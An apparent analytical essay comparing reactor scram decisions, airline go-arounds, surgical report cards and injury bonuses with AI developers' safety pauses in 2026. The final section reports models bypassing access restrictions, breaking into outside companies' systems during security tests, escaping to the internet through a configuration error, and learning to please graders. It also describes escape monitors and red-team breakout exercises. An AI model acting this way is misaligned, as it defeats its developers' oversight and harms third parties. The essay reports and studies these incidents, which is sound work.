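Workers made errors while returning a drain valve to service after maintenance, and the valve closed completely with the reactor at full power. Water backed up in a feedwater heater, which warms the water returning to the reactor, and then in two moisture separators, which dry the steam between stages of the turbine. If a separator overfills, water can enter the turbine and damage it. The times below come from the NRC's *Cooper Nuclear Station* (2005).

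| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:59:17 | High-level alarm in the feedwater heater |
| 16:00:41 | Reactor power peaks at 103.8% because the feedwater is colder |
| 16:01:24 | High-level alarm in one moisture separator; the procedure calls for a rapid power cut |
| 16:01:37 | High-level alarm in the other separator as well; two procedures now require a manual scram |
| 16:03:18 to 16:04:00 | The alarms clear, though one comes back for about half a minute |
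| 16:04:18 | The crew begins a rapid power cut |
| 16:05:00 | The shift manager logs a decision not to scram |
| 16:06:37 | One separator alarm returns for 23 seconds |
| 16:30:38 | The feedwater heater alarm clears |

The requirement to scram had been in force for more than a minute and a half when the first of the two alarms cleared. After the power cut, the operators checked the alarm procedure and realised they had missed the requirement. They knew that another plant rule required them to carry out such an action even if the condition had since cleared. One crew member recommended a scram and another advised against it. The shift manager telephoned his supervisor, and the decision was to keep running.

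The reason in the log was that the plant was safe and stable and "it would not be a prudent, conservative decision to direct a scram". The shift manager wanted to avoid the extra disturbance, and he justified not scramming with the term the industry uses for a precautionary trip. Operators can reasonably regard a scram from high power as a risk in itself, and this scram was meant to protect the turbine, not the reactor core.

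The inspectors did not accept the reasoning in this case because alarms were still coming in and the reactor had not settled after the power cut. They said it holds only if a crew fully understands why the procedure calls for a scram and has checked that none of the reasons still applies. They found two violations, both of very low safety significance. The company's own review had concluded that the crew was right to stop and verify conditions once the alarms had cleared. The company later changed the rule so that a shift manager may skip certain immediate manual actions when the triggering condition clears at once.

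Waiting improved Cooper's score, because a manual scram at 16:01:37 would have counted and the plant finished the day without a scram. At most, the power cut would have counted as an unplanned power change. The crew's choice therefore matches what the incentive model predicts for a doubtful case, and the crew would also have made it if they honestly believed the logged reason.

Cooper is the most informative of these incidents because the NRC's Office of Investigations looked into motive. It examined whether operators and managers had wilfully failed to follow the procedures, and it had transcripts of interviews with several of them. The NRC did not conclude that anyone had done so. Its published account does not mention an indicator, a scram target or lost output.

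Operators at other plants had also failed to take required manual scram actions. The company already had a file on those events, and it reopened the file because of the one at Cooper.

### Grand Gulf: forty minutes of power swings

On 17 June 2016, operators at Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi, lowered power to about 65% for a routine test of the valves that stop steam reaching the turbine. The control system then failed to reposition other steam valves correctly. *Grand Gulf* (Lochbaum, 2017) explains that when these valves opened too far, reactor pressure fell and more steam bubbles formed in the core. This left less liquid water to slow down neutrons, so power dropped. When the valves closed too far, pressure and power rose.

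Power swung between 63% and 76% for about 40 minutes while workers tried to find the fault, until a system that monitors the core for such swings tripped the reactor automatically. According to Lochbaum's account of the NRC's special inspection, the operators should have tripped it long before. After an instability at the LaSalle plant in Illinois in 1988, the NRC had required boiling-water reactors to have procedures for prompt shutdown when power oscillates by 10% or more. The Grand Gulf operators did not realise that their swings met this criterion.

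Lochbaum blamed the crew's judgement and the plant's tolerance of a recurring fault. Unwanted movements of the same valves had occurred eight times in the previous three years. Operators had reported them, but nobody had found and corrected the cause. Lochbaum, who has praised the scram indicator, did not suggest that it had influenced the crew.

The crew's failure to recognise the criterion explains why they broke a procedure, but it does not fully explain the wait. Forty minutes of unexplained power swings is a good reason for a precautionary trip even if no procedure covers it. The case is also the closest match for the pattern expected from suppressed trips, an automatic trip after a long warning, and the crew had far more time to consider outside pressures than the two minutes at Callaway. But eight earlier episodes probably explain the wait better than the indicator does, because people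 get used to a recurring fault.

Companies do consider how events like this will count toward their performance indicators. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Task Force FAQ Log* (2017) includes a question about how to count a "June 2016 Power Change" at Grand Gulf, which may be the same event. The discussion began in January 2017, seven months later, so it is evidence that the company paid attention to the indicators, but not that the control room operators did.

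### Crews that tripped early

While the total count was in force, other crews acted before any automatic limit was reached. In April 2014, control room operators at Salem shut down a unit to avoid an automatic shutdown, officials there told a trade news service (Industrial Info Resources, *New Jersey's Salem Nuclear Power Plant Cuts Power to Avoid Trip*, 2014). Salem's operators had made the opposite choice 20 years earlier.

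The officials' reason would make sense under either count, and plant staff who cared only about WANO's automatic-only count would have acted the same way.

The two manual trips of 2020 mentioned earlier are clearer examples of crews accepting a counted scram. The trip prompted by a fluid leak is the stronger example, because the problem was in the turbine's systems and the crew did not wait for the protection system to act.

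Salem's grass problem also returned while the total count was in force. *PSEG Nuclear Continues to Battle Grassing* (Industrial Info Resources, 2007) reports that after a storm in the spring of 2007, the station tripped for the third time in a week because of clogged intakes. If operators made any of these trips by hand, they did so at a time when each trip should have increased the pressure from the count.

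These examples show that the total count does not stop crews from tripping the reactor early, but they cannot show how many crews in similar situations waited, since waiting rarely leaves a public record when it turns out well.

### What the missing mentions prove

None of the accounts of Salem, Cooper or Grand Gulf attributes the crew's waiting to an indicator or to pressure to keep generating. The table compares each crew's score with what it would have been after a prompt manual trip.

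| Incident | Count used by the NRC | Outcome | Effect of waiting on the count | Main explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem 1, 1994 | Automatic only | Automatic trip | One scram more | No guidance on when to trip |
| Cooper, 2003 | Total | No trip | One scram fewer | Plant judged stable; a scram would disturb it |
| Grand Gulf, 2016 | Total | Automatic trip | None | Crew did not recognise the trip criterion |

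Waiting improved the score only at Cooper. A crew cannot know in advance how a wait will end, so the outcomes alone do not show what the crews intended. But if the crews had been deciding based on scores, Salem's crew would have tripped the reactor early.

The lack of such mentions is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators often stop before examining motive. The NRC's team at Salem had instructions to establish the sequence of events, assess what the operators did and find the causes of equipment failures. Martin noted that the company's own investigation had named operator errors as a root cause without trying to find out why they happened. At Cooper, the company's first study concentrated on the valve. The company did not open a separate evaluation of the missed scram until April 2004, more than nine months after the event.

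Operators also have little reason to volunteer that they had considered the scram count. Suppose, for illustration, that the count had influenced the crews at both Cooper and Grand Gulf. If investigators had a one-in-ten chance of learning and publishing this in each case, there would be an 81% chance that neither account mentioned it. If the chance were one in two, that would fall to 25%. The Cooper interviews put the chance there closer to one in two, but they were about whether people had knowingly broken a procedure, not what had made a scram seem unattractive.

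Lost revenue is another possible explanation for the delayed trips, and the reports don't test it either. Over the past five years, US reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to 95% power after a scram, according to NukeWorker. For a plant of Callaway's size, 11 days off line would mean about $10 million in lost sales at $30 per megawatt-hour, several times the two-day loss assumed in the incentive model. Long repairs raise the average, and a crew that trips the reactor because of a false alarm can expect to restart much sooner. Even so, if outside pressure delayed these trips, there is at least as much reason to suspect lost output as the scram count.

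Inspection reports also cover only a selected group of incidents. The Cooper crew's failure to scram became public because it broke a written rule. If the same alarms had come in and cleared at a plant whose procedures let the operators decide whether to scram, there would have been no violation to investigate, and the only traces would have been a log entry and a brief power reduction.

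## Studies of scoring in aviation, workplaces and hospitals

Scram records omit cases in which the crew chose to wait, but records in a few other fields include decisions not to act. Airliner flight data include badly flown approaches that ended in uneventful landings, and insurance claims include heart-attack patients who did not have surgery.

### Landings that pilots did not abandon

A go-around, in which pilots abandon a landing, climb away and try again, is probably the closest thing in another industry to a precautionary trip. It takes time and fuel, can make passengers miss connections, and carries some risk of its own. Most airlines require one when an approach is "unstable" below a set height, meaning for example that the aircraft is too fast, off its flight path or not yet set up for landing. Because a written rule applies, the decision is more like the required scram that the Cooper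 crew missed than a trip made purely on judgement.

Pilots rarely follow the rule to abandon the landing and go around when an approach is unstable. According to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. The Foundation studied 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway and judged that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them.

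To find out why pilots continue unstable approaches, the Presage Group, a consultancy to which Curtis belonged, ran an anonymous web survey that 2,340 pilots completed. Each described their most recent unstable approach. Some had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years. To avoid comparing cautious pilots with bold ones, the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall either a go-around or a landing. The table gives the answers of these two groups. Only the differences in perceived risk and peer pressure were statistically significant.

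| Question | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Company reprimands pilots for unstable landings | 50% | 45% |
| Expected company support for a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Judged the approach risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
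| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |

Hardly any pilots thought their company punished go-arounds, and nearly half thought it punished continuing an unstable approach. They continued anyway, mostly, it seems, because they believed the approach was manageable. A similar reason appears in the Cooper log and is the most likely explanation for the long wait at Grand Gulf. Blajev and Curtis attribute much of the pilots' behavior to the "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to treat breaking its rules as normal.

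They also argue that pilots have too little to lose by continuing, since fewer than half of those who had continued expected a reprimand. But the pilots who had gone around gave much the same answer, so this expectation cannot explain why the two groups acted differently, though it might help explain why pilots in both groups so rarely go around.

These answers may be unreliable because the events were on average two to three years old, and a pilot who landed safely has good reason to remember the approach as manageable. The random assignment also seems questionable, since the go-around group made up 16% of the whole sample and the unstable-landing group 36%, which an even split would not produce. Either the odds were unequal or pilots asked about a go-around dropped out of the survey at a higher rate.

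The bigger problem for the comparison with reactors is that nobody counted go-arounds against these pilots the way the NRC counts manual trips. The survey is therefore evidence that professionals usually continue even when a cautious act brings little official penalty. So taking manual trips out of the scram count could leave the main causes of hesitation in place, though reactor crews may well trip far more readily than pilots go around.

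### No-blame rules and a count that rewards caution

A no-blame rule is an airline's promise not to discipline a pilot for going around. Blajev and Curtis did not compare airlines with and without such a rule, so their survey cannot measure its effect. The nearest evidence is that only 3% to 7% of pilots in each group said their company reprimanded go-arounds. Most pilots were in effect already working under a no-blame rule. About 97% of unstable approaches still continued to a landing, so a promise not to punish is clearly not enough to make pilots go around. It may still be necessary, but compliance was already so close to zero that these figures could not show how much lower it would be without the rule.

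Other efforts seem to have done little better. According to CAAS's *To Go-Around or Not to Go-Around*, a workshop flyer from Singapore's aviation authority, industry attempts to improve compliance have "produced little results". The authority had an obvious reason to stress the problem in a flyer promoting a workshop, but the Foundation's figures are consistent with its account. The exceptions are a couple of airlines that told the Foundation, off the record, that their compliance was close to 100%. If that is true, the low rate is not inevitable, but the airlines are anonymous and Blajev and Curtis do not explain how the airlines achieved it.

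The Foundation's remedy included a new measure, the share of an airline's unstable approaches that end in a go-around. It wanted each airline to track this share, set a target for it, and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Curtis (2017) proposed to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, that tracking and targets become international standards.

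The go-around rate rewards caution. If an airline has 400 unstable approaches and 12 go-arounds, a thirteenth go-around raises its score from 3% to 3.25%. An extra precautionary trip makes a reactor's scram rate worse, because that rate is divided by hours of operation, whereas the go-around rate is divided by the number of occasions when the crew should have acted.

A regulator could build something similar for reactors in cases where a procedure requires a manual trip, because plant computers log the alarms. At Cooper, the result would have been one required scram and none carried out. The regulator could not do this for smoke or for readings that make no sense, because nobody has defined in advance which of those call for a trip.

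Rewarding go-arounds can also produce needless ones. Flight crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. Blajev and Curtis therefore wanted airlines to relax criteria that require go-arounds from very low-risk approaches, so that pilots would not trade a small risk for a larger one. Counting only automatic scrams can likewise encourage needless manual trips.

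Airlines would also have to look at their compliance data. Only 34 of the 128 managers in a companion survey estimated the industry's rate of compliance with go-around rules, and their average estimate was 20%, about seven times too high. Many flight-data programmes reported an approach only if it broke more than one limit, although most airlines' rules required a go-around after a single breach. Fewer than one in five of the managers who opened the survey completed it, so those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most.

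### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

The strongest evidence that a public score can change a professional's decision comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass operations, and it added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than the database records. A surgeon worried about a ranking could therefore improve it by declining patients who were sicker than their data showed.

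Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using 1987 to 1994 claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states over the same years. They measured how ill patients were before treatment by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year.

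The study examined bypass patients and heart-attack patients. Selection could affect the bypass group, because most bypass operations are elective, but not the heart-attack group, because an ambulance takes those patients to a hospital whatever its ranking. If older people in the two states had simply become healthier, patients in both groups should have been healthier.

In states with report cards, the illness of bypass patients before surgery fell by between 3.7% and 5.3% relative to other states, depending on the measure and on when the report cards are assumed to have taken effect. The illness of heart-attack patients did not fall. The report cards also raised the chance that a heart-attack patient would have a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, and the extra operations all went to healthier patients. Operations also tended to come later, with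 fewer patients having one within a day of admission.

Sicker heart-attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which suggests that the report cards helped steer difficult cases to better hospitals. But costs rose and outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so they could not tell whether hospitals later improved enough to make up for the harm.

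Other researchers had been more positive about New York, where they found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply. Dranove and colleagues object that those studies included only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest candidates, those patients drop out of the figures, and the death rate falls even if nobody operates any better. A falling scram rate could mislead in the same way.

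Surveys of doctors also gave mixed results. In one that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on decisions. Surgeons are trained to put their patients first, so the 63% is striking when compared with the operators in 2000, who dismissed the idea that a scram count would sway them.

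Healthcare Economist's blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that a later study by Chen and Meinecke also found both patient selection and better quality when report cards were public. The post argues that the cards have these effects only when they are public. The claim about quality is hard to reconcile with the worse outcomes in the 2003 paper, but the claim about publicity is plausible. It is relevant to the NRC's indicator, whose colours anyone can look up.

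Surgery resembles a reactor trip in that an act that may be right can worsen a score, and the person deciding has private information that the score cannot take into account. The parallel is weaker in other respects. A surgeon has days to decide and can often send the patient elsewhere, and in New York the published figure carried the surgeon's own name, whereas a scram goes on the plant's record. Like the nuclear examples of distorted behaviour, the surgeons' study is therefore a better guide to slow decisions than to sudden upsets.

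The surgeons' result also shows how small such an effect can be. If counting manual trips reduced them by 5%, detecting the change would take about 18,000 reactor-years under each rule, by the same rough calculation that gave 350 reactor-years for a one-third fall. In total, that is nearly four centuries of operation by the present US fleet. Researchers could detect the effect among surgeons because they had claims for a large share of the country's elderly heart patients.

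### Injuries that workers may not report

Surgeons changed what they did, but people can also improve a score by concealing what happened. The usual example is a workplace bonus for a low injury count. BP's Texas City refinery had such a scheme when an explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others in March 2005. An independent panel later found that workers at the refinery had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. This does not prove that the bonuses discouraged reporting, since workers can fear reprisals without them.

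GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, found very little evidence on how safety incentive schemes affect injury reporting. Of 26 studies published between 2001 and 2011, six examined incentive schemes, and two of those measured the effect on reporting. Both found no effect. Only one, a survey of nurses in two states, covered bonuses for low injury counts, while the other covered rewards for safe behaviour, such as suggesting improvements. Both relied on workers' own accounts of how often they or their colleagues reported injuries, which is a poor way to detect injuries that workers conceal.

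A third study found that bonuses for low injury counts made no difference to recorded injury rates, whereas rewards for safe behaviour reduced them. If the bonuses had led many workers to hide injuries, the recorded rate should have fallen, so the result is mild evidence against much concealment in that sample. It also gives no support for using the bonuses.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials, several of whom still expected such bonuses to discourage reporting. They thought the risk was greatest when an injury was minor, the reward was large, or a whole team lost its bonus because of one member's report. The clearest measured effect came from a different policy, drug testing after accidents. Researchers found evidence that it discouraged workers at a large retail chain from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide.

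Companies seem to put more internal pressure on a count when outsiders take an interest in it. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates ran count-based bonus schemes, compared with 13% of the others. The samples were small, and larger firms were much more likely to have such schemes, so customers may not have caused the difference. The pattern still resembles Hickman's account of utilities setting their own scram limits below the NRC's.

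Little of this carries over directly to reactor trips, because a crew cannot hide a scram the way a worker can hide a minor injury. Unreported injuries are more like the unreported maintenance defects that INPO described in 1989. GAO concluded that how a company manages safety matters more to reporting than any single scheme, and three of the four relevant studies found more reporting where workers could talk openly about safety.

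In June 2011 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates US workplaces, barred companies with bonuses based on injury counts from the programme that exempts its best performers from routine inspections. It later agreed to apply a similar policy to its other voluntary schemes. In 2011 the evidence that such bonuses suppress injury reports was about as weak as the evidence behind NEI's request of 2000 on manual scrams.

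## AI developers' pauses in 2026 and how they were recorded

In 2026 the largest AI developers repeatedly halted some of their own work for safety reasons. They made these decisions over days or months, whereas a reactor crew may have two minutes. In that respect the pauses are more like decisions about maintenance backlogs and elective surgery, where there is better evidence that a score can distort a decision.

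A developer can pause at several stages. It first pretrains a model on a huge body of data, which is usually the longest and most expensive stage. It then uses reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks in software environments. Staff test the model and use it internally before releasing it. In 2026 companies usually stopped one or two of these activities and continued the others.

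### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its first pause of the summer in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. Staff had been trying out a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and it sometimes got around restrictions on what it could access. OpenAI's tests had not covered this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It did not give the dates of the pause, but limited access had been back for several weeks when the post appeared.

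A day later, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that immediately after the incident OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a restricted way of running code, then checked the remaining work case by case.

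According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had also halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the training environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, though OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

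OpenAI paused some work on Astra, its next flagship model, on a different basis. The company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" level for cybersecurity in advance. A model can reach this level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It required the strictest security for all work on the model and stopped any work that did not yet comply. A significant number of these workloads were still paused on 18 August. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, but that the new safeguards were good enough to release it with restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

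In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents (models that act through software tools) try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways out, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before restarting on 1 October. The company had disclosed the pause by 25 September but did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

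During the same pause, OpenAI shelved the release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

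Anthropic could still pause when it chose to, and it did so several times. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August 2026, covers most of these decisions. In February it discarded three days of RL training on its model Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please whatever graded it instead of doing the task properly. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and returned those to use only after fixing them.

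The summer's pauses followed incidents like OpenAI's. Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during security tests run by outside partners. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Both had restarted by 31 August under new rules, including a check before each test that the environment is sealed off from the internet.

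Anthropic also stopped using higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most RL training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better monitor.

The longest pause came in the autumn, when Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The aim was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which he wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

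Smaller-scale research continued and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

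Meta's pause is the least documented. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta had disclosed in early August that a Muse model broke into another company's system during a security test. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

### Preset thresholds and judgement

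The Astra decision is the only one of these pauses that followed a threshold set in advance.

| What stopped | How long | Made public | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Not given | 20 July, weeks after access resumed | Judgement |
| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | 7 August | Preset threshold, not yet confirmed |
| OpenAI: RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks | 18 August | Judgement |
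| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | 18 August | Judgement |
| OpenAI: RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | By 25 September | Judgement |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | 28 September | Judgement |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests | Under six weeks | 31 August | Judgement |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, some longer | 31 August | Judgement |
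| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | 26 October and 30 November | Judgement |
| Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Open-ended | 30 November | Judgement |
| Meta: release of Muse | Not given | Mid-September | Judgement |

Even the Astra pause differed from an automatic trip, because people made the decision. OpenAI's staff assessed the model, could not decide whether it had reached the limit, and tightened the controls anyway. The nearest reactor equivalent is a crew that trips the reactor as its procedures require, without waiting for the last instrument to confirm the condition. The later assessment showed that the caution was justified.

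AI developers have something close to automatic trips, but these can stop only single tasks, not a company's whole training programme. Anthropic installed a classifier, a small model that detects one kind of behaviour, in its test environments. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule is more like a written trip procedure. When the system reports a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the report is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule therefore favours stopping when in doubt, whereas the crew at Cooper kept the reactor running while alarms were still coming in. Anthropic's experience shows why such a rule could matter. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine problems in training environments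 as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on their most advanced models. Without it, a run would stop by default. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that its own documents cannot yet be as rigorous.

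Anthropic's February change, by contrast, made a required pause discretionary. Incentives matter most when a developer or a reactor crew has a choice. Anthropic still paused after removing the obligation, but those pauses provide little evidence of what it would do if pausing threatened its lead.

Most of the judgement-based pauses came after something had already gone wrong, so they resemble a plant staying shut down for repairs more than a precautionary trip. The clearest precautionary case is Anthropic's pretraining delay, which followed neither an incident nor the crossing of a threshold. Even that was a decision not to start a run, which is easier than stopping one that has already used months of computing. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was also partly precautionary, since the company stopped the release before it could harm any customers.

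### Pauses listed as incidents

Two public lists include pauses alongside failures. One, published by KTVU, a television station in the San Francisco area, gives dated cases in which AI models got around human instructions. Most entries are break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but one is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision was a response to worrying behaviour, so there is a reason to include it, but a reader who counted the entries would attribute one more failure to OpenAI because it had held a model back.

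The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has the same problem. It gave the August pause a separate entry, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026). The explanation for the label concerns what Astra could do rather than the pause, but the pause is in the title, and without the announcement there might have been nothing to list. The OECD notes that the entry is AI-generated and does not represent its official views, so the listing is more an accident of automated sorting than a judgment by the OECD. Even so, the monitor treats a pause much as the NRC's total count treats a precautionary trip.

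### The press

News outlets mostly presented OpenAI's August pause as a sign of trouble. Harrison Dupré's (2026) headline was "OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) opened by calling the announcement an admission that OpenAI's safety rules were outdated. These accounts were not unfair, since the company had just disclosed a serious break-in and was rewriting its framework.

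Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI's pause as a defeat in a contest with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. The contrast was partly misleading. Anthropic's post of 31 August shows that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer, so that pause was either still under way or had only recently ended when Axios published its article on 19 August. OpenAI looked like the company that had given way largely because it announced its pause first.

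Anthropic's announcement in November got a warmer reception, and the coverage emphasised that the company had not acted in response to an incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described the delay as an experiment with speed limits. Anthropic's better press suggests that a pause looks prudent when nothing has visibly gone wrong and like damage control when something has. It does not show that journalists judged the same act differently, because the two companies paused in different circumstances.

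### Governments

Officials said little about the pauses themselves. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a White House official told Axios only that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

Members of Congress focused on the incidents. The earliest break-in dated from April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat, called the company's disclosures "troubling" and argued that nothing in the company's reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A page from the Office of Rep. Lieu presents OpenAI's statement about Astra alongside a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

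This resembles a regulator who penalises the upset but not the trip. But a company that pauses usually has to explain why, and the explanation can expose it to criticism it would otherwise avoid. Casar's office quoted Anthropic's post of 31 August, which also disclosed the company's summer pauses. If lawyers come to see such posts mainly as material for hostile letters, companies may publish less about their pauses even if they keep pausing.

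### Investors

Anthropic's pretraining delay can be compared with its share price because the company had listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, 11 days before the essay announcing the delay appeared. The shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45 on the day the essay appeared, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that they had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before.

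The price rise is decent evidence that the announcement did not frighten shareholders, but hardly any evidence that they approved or that investors reward pauses. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had also disclosed that the company was putting off pretraining a new model for more than a month, so investors who had read it already knew most of what the essay told them about the delay.

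The prospectus listed the delay among its risk factors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. This was routine, since securities law gives companies good reason to list anything that might hurt returns. But the same pause was recorded as a business risk in October and as responsible leadership in November.

Amodei and OpenAI both describe the losses from pausing as real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He considers six weeks a long time when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. According to Tech Trenches, he had written in October that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding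 back Mythos from February to June.

OpenAI said its summer security work had caused "great cost and delays" to research, and that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. In November it said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It added that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Both companies are lobbying for rules that would bind their competitors, so they have reason to stress these burdens. But the claim is plausible and matches the reactor case, where lost output probably matters more than any mark on the record.

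### Critics who wanted more

Some of the sharpest criticism of Anthropic's delay came from people who favour slowing down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, whereas Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". They also use the word "pause" differently. Amodei calls a six-week delay "pacing", though the headline on StanislavKrym's post called it a pause.

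Another commentator, thezvi, accepted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term. He also thought that outsiders could not always tell when the company had been forced into a choice.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone could check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin the training run. It accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the company kept selling new models throughout the autumn, including one released ten days before the listing, and the delay affected a training run that no customer could see.

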